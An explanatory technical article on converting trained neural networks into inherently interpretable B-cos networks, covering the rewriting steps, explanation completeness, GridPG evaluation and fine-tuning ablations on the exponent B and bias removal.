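# Converting Trained Neural Networks into Inherently Interpretable Ones, and How Much Accuracy They Keep

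## What it means to convert a trained network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, usually adds a constant (a bias term), and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and bias terms, batch by batch, until the outputs fit the example data. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained weights. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights. Anyone who has them can recompute every step of a decision, but those steps do not explain the decision in a way a person could understand.

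Converting a network means altering it after training so that its own computation becomes easier to explain, and then usually fine-tuning it to recover lost accuracy. The idea borrows from two older approaches, post-hoc explanation and inherently interpretable networks. Post-hoc explanation leaves the trained network unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its decisions. An inherently interpretable network has an architecture whose own computation provides the explanation, and until recently building one meant training it from scratch.

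### Post-hoc explanations and inherent interpretability

Many post-hoc explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, from the top layer downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that describes what the network learned should change. The maps from Guided Backprop, a method that works backwards from the output and discards negative values on the way, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a trained network. Plain gradients (how far the output moves when a pixel changes slightly) passed the test, as did GradCAM, which computes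 a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. The result therefore counts against only some saliency methods. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that ordinary training optimises only prediction, so nothing in it creates the internal structure that explanation methods assume. One of their examples is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off a network's internal activations, which can be perfectly accurate even when the network doesn't use the concept. Another is blanking out part of an input to see how the output changes. If training included no blanked inputs, the change may reflect extrapolation and reveal little about the missing part. These researchers have a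 stake in the argument because they trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, with named concepts built in. But they concede that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, and object only that nothing guarantees it.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), offers a usable test for telling inherent interpretability from post-hoc interpretability. A method is inherent (the survey's word is "intrinsic") if the components it interprets are part of the network's computation, so that editing them directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because deleting it leaves the network unchanged. The survey gives more credit to post-hoc methods that intervene inside the network, but finds their results too fine-grained to assemble easily into an account of the whole. Inherent interpretability is also limited in scope. Madsen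 and colleagues define it as a guarantee for specified questions, and they do not claim that anyone can understand every neuron of such a network.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so most people can't afford to train an inherently interpretable version. Conversion instead reuses the weights of a network that has already been trained. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from conversion because they think fine-tuning only rearranges representations formed in earlier training.

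### What an ordinary network computes for one input

Many image classifiers use the ReLU as their non-linear function. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network shows the consequence:

y = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

For the input (3, 1), the bracket equals 3, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and y is 6. The network computes 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 for this input. For the input (1, 3), the bracket equals −1, the ReLU outputs zero, and the formula becomes 0x₁ + 0x₂ + 0. The coefficients and constant of the linear formula therefore depend on the input.

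The same holds for networks of any size. Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that input x switches on and a 0 for each of the others. A network with two layers of weights computes W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. Each further layer adds another weight matrix and another diagonal matrix to the product W(x). W(x) is also the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so one backward pass computes it.

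W(x) can be used to explain the network's output, but the explanation leaves out the bias term. Multiplying each entry of W(x) by the matching entry of the input gives attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel contributed. In the small network, the input (3, 1) gets attributions of 2 × 3 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2. These add up to 4, but the output was 6, because the bias term added the other 2.

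Attributions that add up exactly to the output have the property of completeness. Some authors instead measure from a baseline input, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes, so that the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals its gradient times the input, which makes W(x)x complete. If the network has bias terms, an exact sum must also include terms for the biases in every layer. These can be turned into maps, but Arya and colleagues observe that merging the maps into one picture requires a choice of post-processing, and that every choice has trade-offs.

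The missing part, b(x), can be large. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a network that classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly from its bias term alone, when guessing among the 100 classes gets about 1%. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a network's two highest class scores came from b(x). This depended on the type of normalisation layer, which rescales activations to keep training stable. The bias made up most of the gap with batch or instance normalisation but hardly any of it with layer normalisation.

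Removing the biases would make W(x) complete, but W(x) would usually still look like noise. Part of the reason is visible in a plain linear classifier. Its best weights mark the boundary between classes, so they depend on the background and whatever else the classifier has to tell apart, as well as on the object. A picture of the weights therefore need not resemble the object.

Some researchers think this verdict on ordinary networks is too harsh. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the network and its outputs unchanged and soften only the backward pass, so that a ReLU close to its threshold counts as partly on. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three pretrained architectures, replacing the gradient with the softened version improved 46 of 60 comparisons across measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. The network keeps its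 accuracy and needs no further training. But the softened matrix is not the one that multiplied the input, so its attributions need not sum to the output, and the method remains post-hoc.

### The B-cos transformation

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the linear step itself. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by the input x, entry by entry, and adds the results. Their replacement, the B-cos transformation, computes

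B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and ŵᵀx is the ordinary weighted sum. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the input is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer chooses the exponent B. Setting B = 1 removes the extra factor and leaves an ordinary linear unit.

Take a unit with weight (1, 0) and feed it four inputs, all of length 5:

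| Input | Cosine with the weight | Linear unit (B = 1) | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weight (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the linear unit outputs 3. The B-cos unit with B = 2 multiplies this by 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight, and outputs 1.8. For the input (5, 0), which has the same length, the B-cos unit outputs 5. This is the maximum for any input of length 5, and only an input pointing exactly along the weight reaches it.

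During training, this limit pushes weights to resemble inputs. An ordinary unit can raise its output by growing its weights, but a B-cos unit has weights of fixed length and can raise its output for a given input only by turning them towards it. If the weight above turned to (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) would give 5 instead of 1.8. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and falls as the score of the correct class rises. Because every layer's output is limited, a high score requires well-aligned weights throughout the network, so training turns the weights towards patterns that recur in the images of a class. This effect is called alignment pressure, and a higher B strengthens it.

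The researchers illustrate the effect with two toy problems that share one cluster of points and differ in the other. With B = 1, the best weights for recognising the shared cluster are very different in the two problems, but with a high B they settle on the same direction in both. Raising B also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while the explanations located the evidence better.

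For any given input, a stack of B-cos layers is equivalent to a single matrix. Each unit's cosine factor is a number that scales down its row of the layer's weight matrix, so the layers can be multiplied together. Suppose a first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B = 2. The input (3, 4) gives outputs of 1.8 and 3.2. For a second-layer unit with weight (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.64. The cosine between its weight and (1.8, 3.2) is about 0.991, so its output is about 3.61. Collapsing both layers gives W(x) ≈ (0.357, 0.635), and the attributions 0.357 × 3 ≈ 1.07 and 0.635 × 4 ≈ 2.54 add up to the same 3.61. If the second layer also added a bias of 2, the output would be 5.61 but the attributions would still sum to 3.61, which is why B-cos networks omit bias terms.

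A network whose output equals W(x)x in this way is a dynamic linear network. Other common components fit the scheme with small changes. Attention, which transformers use to mix information between positions, already multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Normalisation layers fit once the designer removes the constants they add. Vision transformers are a small exception because they add a learned code for each position to the image patches, and attributions to the image alone miss that contribution.

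Complete attributions can also fail to predict the effect of removing an input. Madsen and colleagues require a faithful explanation to predict this. For the input (3, 4), the single unit in the table attributes 1.8 to the first number and nothing to the second, which correctly sums to the output of 1.8. But setting the second number to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then lines up with the weight.

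### B-cos networks trained from scratch

The design grew out of *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), which built networks from units that compute a new weight vector for each input, with a similar limit on the output. These networks trained slowly, and the paper has no results for the full ImageNet dataset, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper also introduced the grid pointing game (GridPG), the test that most later work on B-cos networks uses.

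GridPG tiles images of different classes into one n × n picture. For each class in the picture, an explanation method assigns attributions to the pixels, and the score is the positive attribution inside that class's tile divided by all the positive attribution in the picture. If the tile with the dog collects 8 units of positive attribution for "dog" and the other tiles collect 2, the score is 0.8. The score is 1 if all the positive attribution falls inside the correct tile. Attribution spread evenly scores 1/n², or about 11% on a 3 × 3 grid and 25% on a 2 × 2 grid. The grids use images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. GridPG measures only whether the attribution falls in the correct tile.

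In 2022, Böhle and colleagues adapted standard architectures by replacing every linear and convolutional layer with a B-cos version and removing the ReLUs, max-pooling and batch normalisation. They then trained the networks on ImageNet from scratch. Compared with the ordinary pretrained networks, accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher for VGG-11 and lower for the other three: 1.1 points for DenseNet-121, 1.6 for ResNet-34 and 1.9 for InceptionNet. Training and inference took up to 60% longer. They describe this as "converting" architectures, but they reused only the layout of each network and none of its trained weights.

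The 2023 paper by Böhle, Singh and colleagues (published in a journal in 2024) restored normalisation layers and added vision transformers. After a standard 90 passes through the training data, the convolutional networks scored 0.2 to 2.0 points below the published accuracy of their ordinary counterparts. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points and the largest lost 0.7, while ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 under a longer schedule. Compared with ordinary convolutional networks that the researchers trained without bias terms, which B-cos networks also lack, the deficit disappeared and several B-cos networks were more accurate.

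On the 3 × 3 grid, the convolutional networks on the 90-pass schedule scored between 85.6% and 93.4%. Integrated Gradients, a widely used post-hoc method, scored 63 to 69 points lower on the ordinary networks. For ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues report that the ordinary network's own W(x)x scored 21.4%, about twice chance. The B-cos version trained from scratch scored 87.4% and was about one point less accurate than the ordinary network.

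Even without bias terms, some of the networks learned to reproduce the effect of one. They drew positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The attributions showed this accurately but were hard to read. Böhle and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training targets so that wrong classes should score zero, whereas the earlier loss had pushed their scores far below zero.

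Other researchers have since applied the transformation to image generators, in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), and to graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, show that a graph neural network is dynamic linear if each node sums the messages from its neighbours and B-cos layers do the rest of the computation. The output then splits exactly into one contribution from each feature of each node.

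Using B-cos networks instead of ordinary ones of the same depth and width lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a set of molecules tested against HIV. It raised the score from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits turned into graphs. On three other datasets, where the nodes that determined the answer were known, the overlap between those nodes and the ones the explanation picked out was 0.84, 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.57, 0.83 and 0.63 for the best competing method on each. An explanation took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 60 milliseconds or more for the post-hoc methods.

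None of this is conversion in the sense used here, because Groß and colleagues replace the inner layers of an existing architecture and train the result from scratch, keeping no weights from a trained graph network. Their accuracy losses come from the design and do not show how much accuracy a trained graph network would lose if someone altered and fine-tuned it.

### What a conversion can expose

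Arya and colleagues converted trained image classifiers by starting from the trained weights, changing the layers to B-cos layers without biases, and fine-tuning. This kind of conversion exposes input attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel, or each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text model, contributed to a decision.

Other conversions expose named concepts. The designer adds a concept bottleneck, a layer of variables with labels such as "sports", and makes the prediction pass through it. In the additive version that Madsen and colleagues describe, the score for an output is the sum of one contribution per concept plus a remainder that no concept covers. The sum is exact, but a label may be incomplete. The "sports" variable, for example, might also carry information about gender. *FaCT* (2025) combines concepts with attributions, using B-cos layers to trace each concept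 forwards to the output and back to the pixels that evoked it.

The remaining option is to simplify the model's internal wiring. The converter cuts most of the connections inside a language model, or replaces a component that is hard to analyse with a simpler one. This leaves a researcher fewer paths to follow when tracing how the model reached a decision, though the model still does not explain its decisions by itself. Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity of this kind can make training harder and may make the model less expressive.

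## Rewriting an image classifier as a B-cos network without changing its output

Arya and colleagues call their conversion method B-cosification. It first changes how the program computes each layer while keeping the network's outputs exactly the same. It then removes the bias terms and raises the exponent B, which changes the outputs, so the network needs fine-tuning.

The first half is possible because a B-cos layer with B = 1 is an ordinary linear layer, as long as the weights keep their trained lengths. An ordinary network is therefore a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms. But the B-cos networks that researchers had trained from scratch differed from ordinary ones in other ways too. Arya and colleagues list six differences and what they chose for the converted network in each case:

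| Property | Ordinary network | B-cos network trained from scratch | B-cosified network | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 3 | 6 | 6 | Explanations in colour |
| Normalised input | Yes | No | Yes | Same input values as in the original training |
| Weights scaled to length 1 | No | Yes | No | Same output as the original network |
| Activation function | ReLU | None | ReLU | Suits the trained weights and the explanations |
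| Bias terms | Yes | No | No | Complete explanations |
| Exponent B | 1 | 2 | 2 | Weights that align with the input |

The choices in the first four rows leave the output unchanged, and those in the last two change it. The first four are easy to check, because the original and rewritten networks should produce the same class scores for the same images, up to rounding error.

### Six colour channels from three

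An ordinary classifier receives three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 1. A B-cos network receives six: r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g and 1−b. Böhle and colleagues add the extra channels because a pixel whose values are all zero contributes nothing to an output of the form W(x)x. With three channels, black pixels therefore can't count as evidence, and training favours bright regions. With six channels, each pixel's values add up to 3, so dark and bright pixels carry the same amount of signal.

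Using six channels also makes it possible to recover a pixel's colour from the weights when drawing the explanation. Alignment pressure turns the weights towards the input but doesn't constrain their length, so only their direction can indicate colour. With three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0). With six channels, the two pixels become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which point in different directions.

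To turn weights into a picture, the researchers rescale the two weights for r and 1−r so that they add up to 1, then use the rescaled weight for r as the amount of red. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the red value is 0.75. They do the same for green and blue. They draw only pixels whose total contribution is positive, and make pixels with longer weight vectors more opaque.

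The first layer of a trained classifier has weights for only three channels. Arya and colleagues build the six from these three with the help of a standard preprocessing step. Ordinary classifiers normalise each colour channel by subtracting its mean μ over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation σ, so a red value r becomes r′ = (r − μ)/σ. The channel 1−r has mean 1−μ and the same standard deviation, so its normalised value is

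((1 − r) − (1 − μ))/σ = −r′

The extra channels hold the same numbers as the original ones with the sign flipped. If w is the trained weight for red, the rewritten layer uses w/2 for r and −w/2 for 1−r:

(w/2) × r′ + (−w/2) × (−r′) = w × r′

The rewritten layer computes the same output as the original. For example, with a red value of 0.6, a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, the normalised red value is 0.115/0.229 ≈ 0.502. If the trained weight is 0.8, the original layer computes 0.8 × 0.502 ≈ 0.402. In the rewritten layer, the extra channel has the value 0.4 and the mean 0.515, so it normalises to −0.502. The weights are now 0.4 for the red channel and −0.4 for the extra one, so the products are 0.4 × 0.502 ≈ 0.201 and −0.4 × −0.502 ≈ 0.201, which add up to about 0.402.

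Other ways of dividing the weight, such as 0.8 and 0, would give the same sum. The even split becomes useful once B rises above 1, because it also keeps the cosine between weights and input the same as with three channels. An uneven split would reduce the cosine and weaken the layer's output.

Normalising the input loses some of the benefits of using six channels. A pixel whose colour equals the dataset mean becomes six zeros and can't contribute, just as black pixels couldn't with three channels. The direction of a pixel's vector also no longer identifies its colour uniquely, since a pixel slightly redder than the mean has the same direction as one much redder. Arya and colleagues normalise anyway, because the trained weights were fitted to normalised images.

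### ReLU, GELU and attention as weights that depend on the input

B-cos layers with B above 1 are non-linear, so a network built from them doesn't need activation functions. At B = 1 the layers are linear, so the rewritten network needs its ReLUs to compute the same function as the original. Arya and colleagues also keep the ReLUs after raising B.

They justify this through MaxOut, an activation function that computes two weighted sums of the same input and passes on the larger one. Böhle and colleagues had used it in their 2022 networks. Whichever sum is larger, the output is still a set of weights multiplied by the input, so W(x) can include it. A ReLU is a MaxOut unit whose second set of weights is all zeros:

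max(vᵀx, 0ᵀx) = ReLU(vᵀx)

Replacing MaxOut with ReLU also keeps the pressure on weights to align with the input. A MaxOut unit outputs a large value only if at least one of its two weight vectors aligns well with the input, and a ReLU unit does so only if its single weight vector aligns well. Böhle and colleagues preferred MaxOut because their networks, which had no normalisation layers, were easier to train with it. They suspected that ReLU units were getting stuck at zero, a problem that should matter less for a network that already works.

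Arya and colleagues tried removing the ReLUs from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, as part of a full conversion with fine-tuning. This version reached 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the version that kept the ReLUs. The GridPG scores were similar, at 86.0% without the ReLUs and 86.8% with them.

Vision transformers mostly use another activation function, GELU:

GELU(z) = z × (0.5 + 0.5 × erf(z/√2))

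Here erf is the error function, and the bracket is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. For z = 1 the bracket is 0.84, so the output is 0.84. For z = −1 it is 0.16, so the output is −0.16. Arya and colleagues treat the bracket as a weight that depends on the input. GELU then enters W(x) the same way ReLU does, but with fractions instead of ones and zeros.

An ordinary gradient no longer gives W(x). At z = 1 the gradient of GELU is about 1.08, because it also counts how the factor multiplying z changes with z. To get the weight of 0.84, the program has to hold that factor fixed during the backward pass. It also has to hold fixed the cosine factor in a B-cos layer with B above 1 and the attention weights in a transformer.

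Attention works on a set of vectors, one for each image patch. If X is the matrix of these vectors, the attention layer computes

A(X)VX

where V is a matrix of trained weights and A(X) holds the attention weights, which determine how much each patch takes from every other patch. The layer computes A(X) from the patches themselves. Suppose the attention weights for one patch are 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for its neighbour. Its output is 0.7Vx₁ + 0.3Vx₂, which is linear in the two patches once the attention weights are known. The layer is therefore already dynamic linear. In their own vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues left the computation of A(X) and V as it was. They put a B-cos transformation only in the layer that combines the outputs of several attention heads, because this gave the best results.

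This way of reading attention does not explain why the network attended where it did, even though the attributions can add up exactly to the output. The neighbour in the example may have mattered mainly because it helped set the attention weights to 0.7 and 0.3, but the attributions count only the 0.3Vx₂ it contributed.

### Why the weights can keep their trained lengths

B-cos networks trained from scratch scale every weight vector to length 1. In an ordinary trained network, these vectors have many different lengths, and scaling them all to 1 would change the network's behaviour unpredictably. Arya and colleagues leave the lengths unchanged. This preserves the output, but it seems to remove the pressure on weights to align with their inputs, since a unit could raise its output by lengthening its weight vector instead.

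Batch normalisation, which follows the convolutional layers in networks such as ResNet, cancels the effect of the weights' length. For each unit, it subtracts the mean output over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by one trained number and adds another. Suppose a unit outputs 2, 4 and 6 for three images. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the weights become five times as long, the outputs become 10, 20 and 30. The mean and standard deviation also grow fivefold, so the normalised values do not change.

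The cosine factor does not depend on the length of the weights, so for any B, making a unit's weights longer does not change its output after batch normalisation. Scaling the weights to length 1 was therefore redundant wherever the later B-cos networks had batch normalisation after the B-cos layer.

As Arya and colleagues point out, this holds only if a normalisation layer follows every B-cos layer, which is not always the case. A standard classifier doesn't normalise the class scores from its last layer. Each block of a vision transformer has two linear layers with only a GELU between them, and GELU doesn't preserve scale. For example, GELU(5) is about 5.0, while five times GELU(1) is about 4.2.

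Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, does not cancel the effect of scaling each weight vector to length 1. It computes one mean and one standard deviation across all the units, so it cancels only a factor that they all share, whereas this scaling multiplies each unit by a different factor. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, so changing the weights' lengths at that point alters the output unless the averages are recomputed.

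Arya and colleagues nevertheless use unscaled weights for all their networks and report consistently good results. In vision transformers, where the argument is weakest, scaling the weights to length 1 made most of the networks they tested more accurate after fine-tuning.

### Classifying each position before averaging

The table of six differences between converted and ordinary networks doesn't include all of them. For example, the order of the last two steps also changes. An ordinary ResNet averages its features over all image positions and then applies the classifier layer, while the B-cosified version applies the classifier at each position and then averages the scores.

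A linear classifier gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging over positions. Suppose the classifier weight is (1, 0) and two positions have features (5, 0) and (0, 5). Classifying first gives scores of 5 and 0, which average to 2.5. Averaging first gives the features (2.5, 2.5), which also score 2.5. With B = 2, classifying first still gives 2.5, but averaging first gives 2.5 × 0.707 ≈ 1.77, because the score is multiplied by the cosine between the averaged features and the weight.

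The swap therefore doesn't change the output while B is 1, but it greatly affects the explanations after B is raised. When Arya and colleagues raised B and fine-tuned ResNet-18, the version that classified before averaging scored 86.8% on GridPG, compared with 63.8% for the version that averaged first, although both were 71.5% accurate.

Arya and colleagues make two other unlisted changes that, like removing biases and increasing B, alter the output. They replace the max-pooling near the input with average pooling, and they stop batch normalisation from subtracting the mean. The mean is a stored constant after training, so subtracting it acts as a bias.

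### Explanations before fine-tuning

After the rewriting, W(x) has six channels and can be drawn in colour. Arya and colleagues drew it for networks before any fine-tuning and found the pictures hard to interpret. They attributed this to the lack of alignment pressure in the original training.

The rewriting could not have improved the attributions, because each pair of channels contributes exactly what the single original channel did, so every pixel's attribution stays the same. The colours carry little information either. Because the first layer uses w/2 and −w/2, the two entries of W(x) for each colour are also equal and opposite. They add up to zero, so rescaling them to sum to 1 fails unless the program first deals with the negative entry. If it sets that entry to zero, every colour value becomes 0 or 1, and the picture shows only the sign of each weight.

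The GridPG scores are correspondingly low. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scored 20.2%, about the same as ResNet-18 (21%), while a B-cos DenseNet-121 trained from scratch scored 92.3%. Better training of the original network didn't raise the GridPG score. Arya and colleagues tested two sets of weights for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. The second set, trained longer on more varied images, was more accurate (80.9% against 76.1%) but scored 24.2% on GridPG, against 24.8% for the first.

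The underlying difference, according to Groß and colleagues, is that only a B-cos network has a W(x) whose entries measure how well the weights align with the input. The rewritten network's attributions are also still incomplete because it keeps its bias terms.

Arya and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may be closer to inherently interpretable ones than researchers had thought. The fact that a network can be rewritten in B-cos form is by itself weak evidence for this, because every linear layer is by definition a B-cos layer with B = 1. A better test is how much fine-tuning a network needs before its explanations become readable.

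## Fine-tuning the rewritten classifier for readable explanations

Raising B to 2 and removing the biases reduce the rewritten network's accuracy until fine-tuning restores it. The readable explanations also depend on fine-tuning, because raising B doesn't change the weights, and they align with patterns in the images only as fine-tuning proceeds.

To find a good way of making the two changes, Arya and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that vary one choice at a time) on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each version for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. A standard training run from scratch is just as long, so these experiments compare conversion methods but don't show how little fine-tuning would be enough.

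### What the two changes do to a trained network

With B = 2, every unit's output is scaled down by the cosine between its weights and its input. Suppose a unit receives inputs of equal length from two images, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. At B = 1, its outputs for the two images have a ratio of 3 to 1. At B = 1.5 the ratio is about 5 to 1, and at B = 2 it is 9 to 1. Batch normalisation can return the outputs to their usual size by dividing them by their standard deviation, but it can't restore the old ratio. The next layer's weights were trained on the old ratio, and the mismatch grows from layer to layer.

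Networks without normalisation layers have a worse problem. When Böhle and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a higher B made the signal shrink from layer to layer until the output was zero and training stalled. They avoided this by multiplying every layer's output by a fixed constant, about 89 at B = 2, and dividing the final output by a much larger constant.

Removing a bias changes which inputs switch a unit on. In the small network from earlier, y = 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), removing the 1 changes the output for the input (1, 1.5) from 1 to 0. A bias can keep a ReLU unit off when its input is weak. Without one, the unit switches on whenever the angle between its weights and its input is below 90 degrees, however weak the input is.

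Ordinary networks can depend heavily on their biases. Böhle and colleagues trained several from scratch without biases in the convolutional and normalisation layers. ResNet-101 scored 7.3 percentage points below its published accuracy, ResNet-50 lost 2.6 points and VGG-11 lost 0.8. A B-cos ResNet-101, which also has no biases, scored only 1.1 points below the published figure, so the B-cos layers seem to make up for much of the accuracy lost by removing biases.

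### How far to raise B, and how fast

Arya and colleagues compared three strategies for B: setting it to its final value immediately, raising it linearly from 1 to 2 over several epochs, and learning it along with the weights. The figures are averages over repeated runs, which differed by half a point or less.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | GridPG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 69.6 | 21.4 |
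| B-cos network trained from scratch | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| Converted, B = 1 | 70.6 | 33.9 |
| Converted, B = 1.5 at once | 71.6 | 84.3 |
| Converted, B = 2 at once | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 5 epochs | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 45 epochs | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Converted, B raised to 2 over 90 epochs | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Converted, B learned | 71.8 | 89.4 |

A separate set of single runs at B = 1, 1.5 and 2 gave almost the same results, with accuracies of 70.7%, 71.6% and 71.5% and GridPG scores of 33.8%, 84.2% and 87.4%.

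Most of the improvement in the explanations comes between B = 1 and B = 1.5, and raising B to 2 adds about three points. Accuracy hardly changes between 1.5 and 2. Every converted version is more accurate than the original, but some of that gain comes from the extra training, since the version with B = 1 also gained a point. A fairer baseline would be the original network with 90 more epochs of ordinary training.

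In the B = 1 row, after 90 epochs of fine-tuning without biases, the attributions were complete but scored only 33.9% on GridPG, where evenly spread attribution scores 11%. This seems to conflict with Satkiewicz and colleagues, who argue that standard pretrained networks already have meaningful alignment between weights and inputs, without retraining. Both results can be right, because Satkiewicz and colleagues look for alignment in a softened matrix that approximates the average of W(x) over small changes to the input, while GridPG here scores the exact W(x) for one image, which can be noisy even if its average is not.

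The more slowly B rose, the lower the accuracy, although Arya and colleagues had reasoned that a gradual rise would disturb the network less and so protect its accuracy. Spreading the rise over all 90 epochs lowered accuracy by 1.3 points compared with setting B = 2 at once. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, probably explains this. It follows a cosine schedule, falling along half a cosine wave from its starting value to almost nothing. When B rises over all 90 epochs, it reaches 1.9 at epoch 81, when the learning rate is about 2% of its starting value, so the weights have little chance to adapt to the final B.

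Learning B gave the best accuracy and GridPG score, beating setting B = 2 from the start by 0.3 and 1.8 points respectively. Arya and colleagues treat the two methods as about equally good and use the simpler one, setting B = 2 from the start, for all their other image classifiers. The network then has its final B from the first epoch, so fine-tuning can also stop early if accuracy and explanations are already good enough.

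The best value of B depends on the kind of network. In the graph networks that Groß and colleagues trained from scratch, B = 1 also hurt accuracy. Raising it to 2 improved the F1 score on the NCI1 compounds from 0.58 to 0.70 and the AUROC on the HIV molecules from 0.75 to 0.79. AUROC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Values above 2 made both scores slightly worse. The layers that update each node in these networks have no other non-linear function, so they are effectively linear at B = 1. A converted ResNet-18 keeps its ReLUs and loses little accuracy at B = 1. In language models, *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found that too high a B reduces the model's capacity and makes its explanations too sparse.

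### Removing the biases

Arya and colleagues compared deleting the biases before fine-tuning with shrinking them during it. They shrank the biases with weight decay, which pulls each one slightly towards zero at every training step, while the classification loss pulls it towards whatever value helps accuracy. A stronger decay setting increases the pull towards zero.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, B = 2 | Accuracy (%) | GridPG (%) |
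|---|---|---|
| Biases kept | 71.2 | 47.2 |
| Biases deleted at once | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| Bias decay 0.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| Bias decay 0.5 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Bias decay 0.9 | 71.6 | 91.2 |

Neither change is enough alone for this network. Deleting the biases but leaving B at 1 gives a GridPG score of 33.9%, raising B to 2 but keeping the biases gives 47.2%, and doing both gives 87.6%. The version that kept the biases was also slightly less accurate than the version without them.

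Strong decay scored 3.6 points higher than immediate deletion, a difference well outside the variation between runs. Arya and colleagues still chose deletion, again for simplicity. Deletion also makes the biases exactly zero, so the attributions add up exactly to the output, while decay can leave small constants behind. Someone who prefers decay could set these constants to zero at the end and measure the accuracy again.

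On ResNet-50, removing the biases hardly changes the GridPG score, so GridPG alone is no reason to remove them. With the first of the two sets of trained weights, single runs scored 92.6% with biases and 92.7% without.

Biases are removed to make the explanations complete, meaning that the attributions for a class add up to its score. GridPG can't measure completeness, because much of a class score could come from the biases while every attribution still falls in the right tile. Completeness can be checked by comparing the sum of the attributions with the class score. If they differ by more than rounding error, the network still contains a constant.

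### The training recipe

Once the rewritten network reproduces the original outputs, Arya and colleagues set B to 2, delete the biases, stop batch normalisation from subtracting its stored mean, and train for 90 epochs with a cosine learning-rate schedule. They use the optimiser AdamW, which adapts each weight's updates to its recent gradients and applies weight decay. The starting learning rate is 0.0001 for convolutional networks and 0.001 for vision transformers.

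Böhle and colleagues trained their convolutional B-cos networks from scratch at a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, a version of the optimiser without this form of weight decay. Conversion starts at a tenth of that rate for these networks, which helps to preserve what the original training learned. Böhle and colleagues also chose plain Adam for their vision transformers, because the layers scale every weight vector to length 1 and shrinking the weights would be pointless. Converted layers don't rescale their weight vectors, so weight decay can have an effect again.

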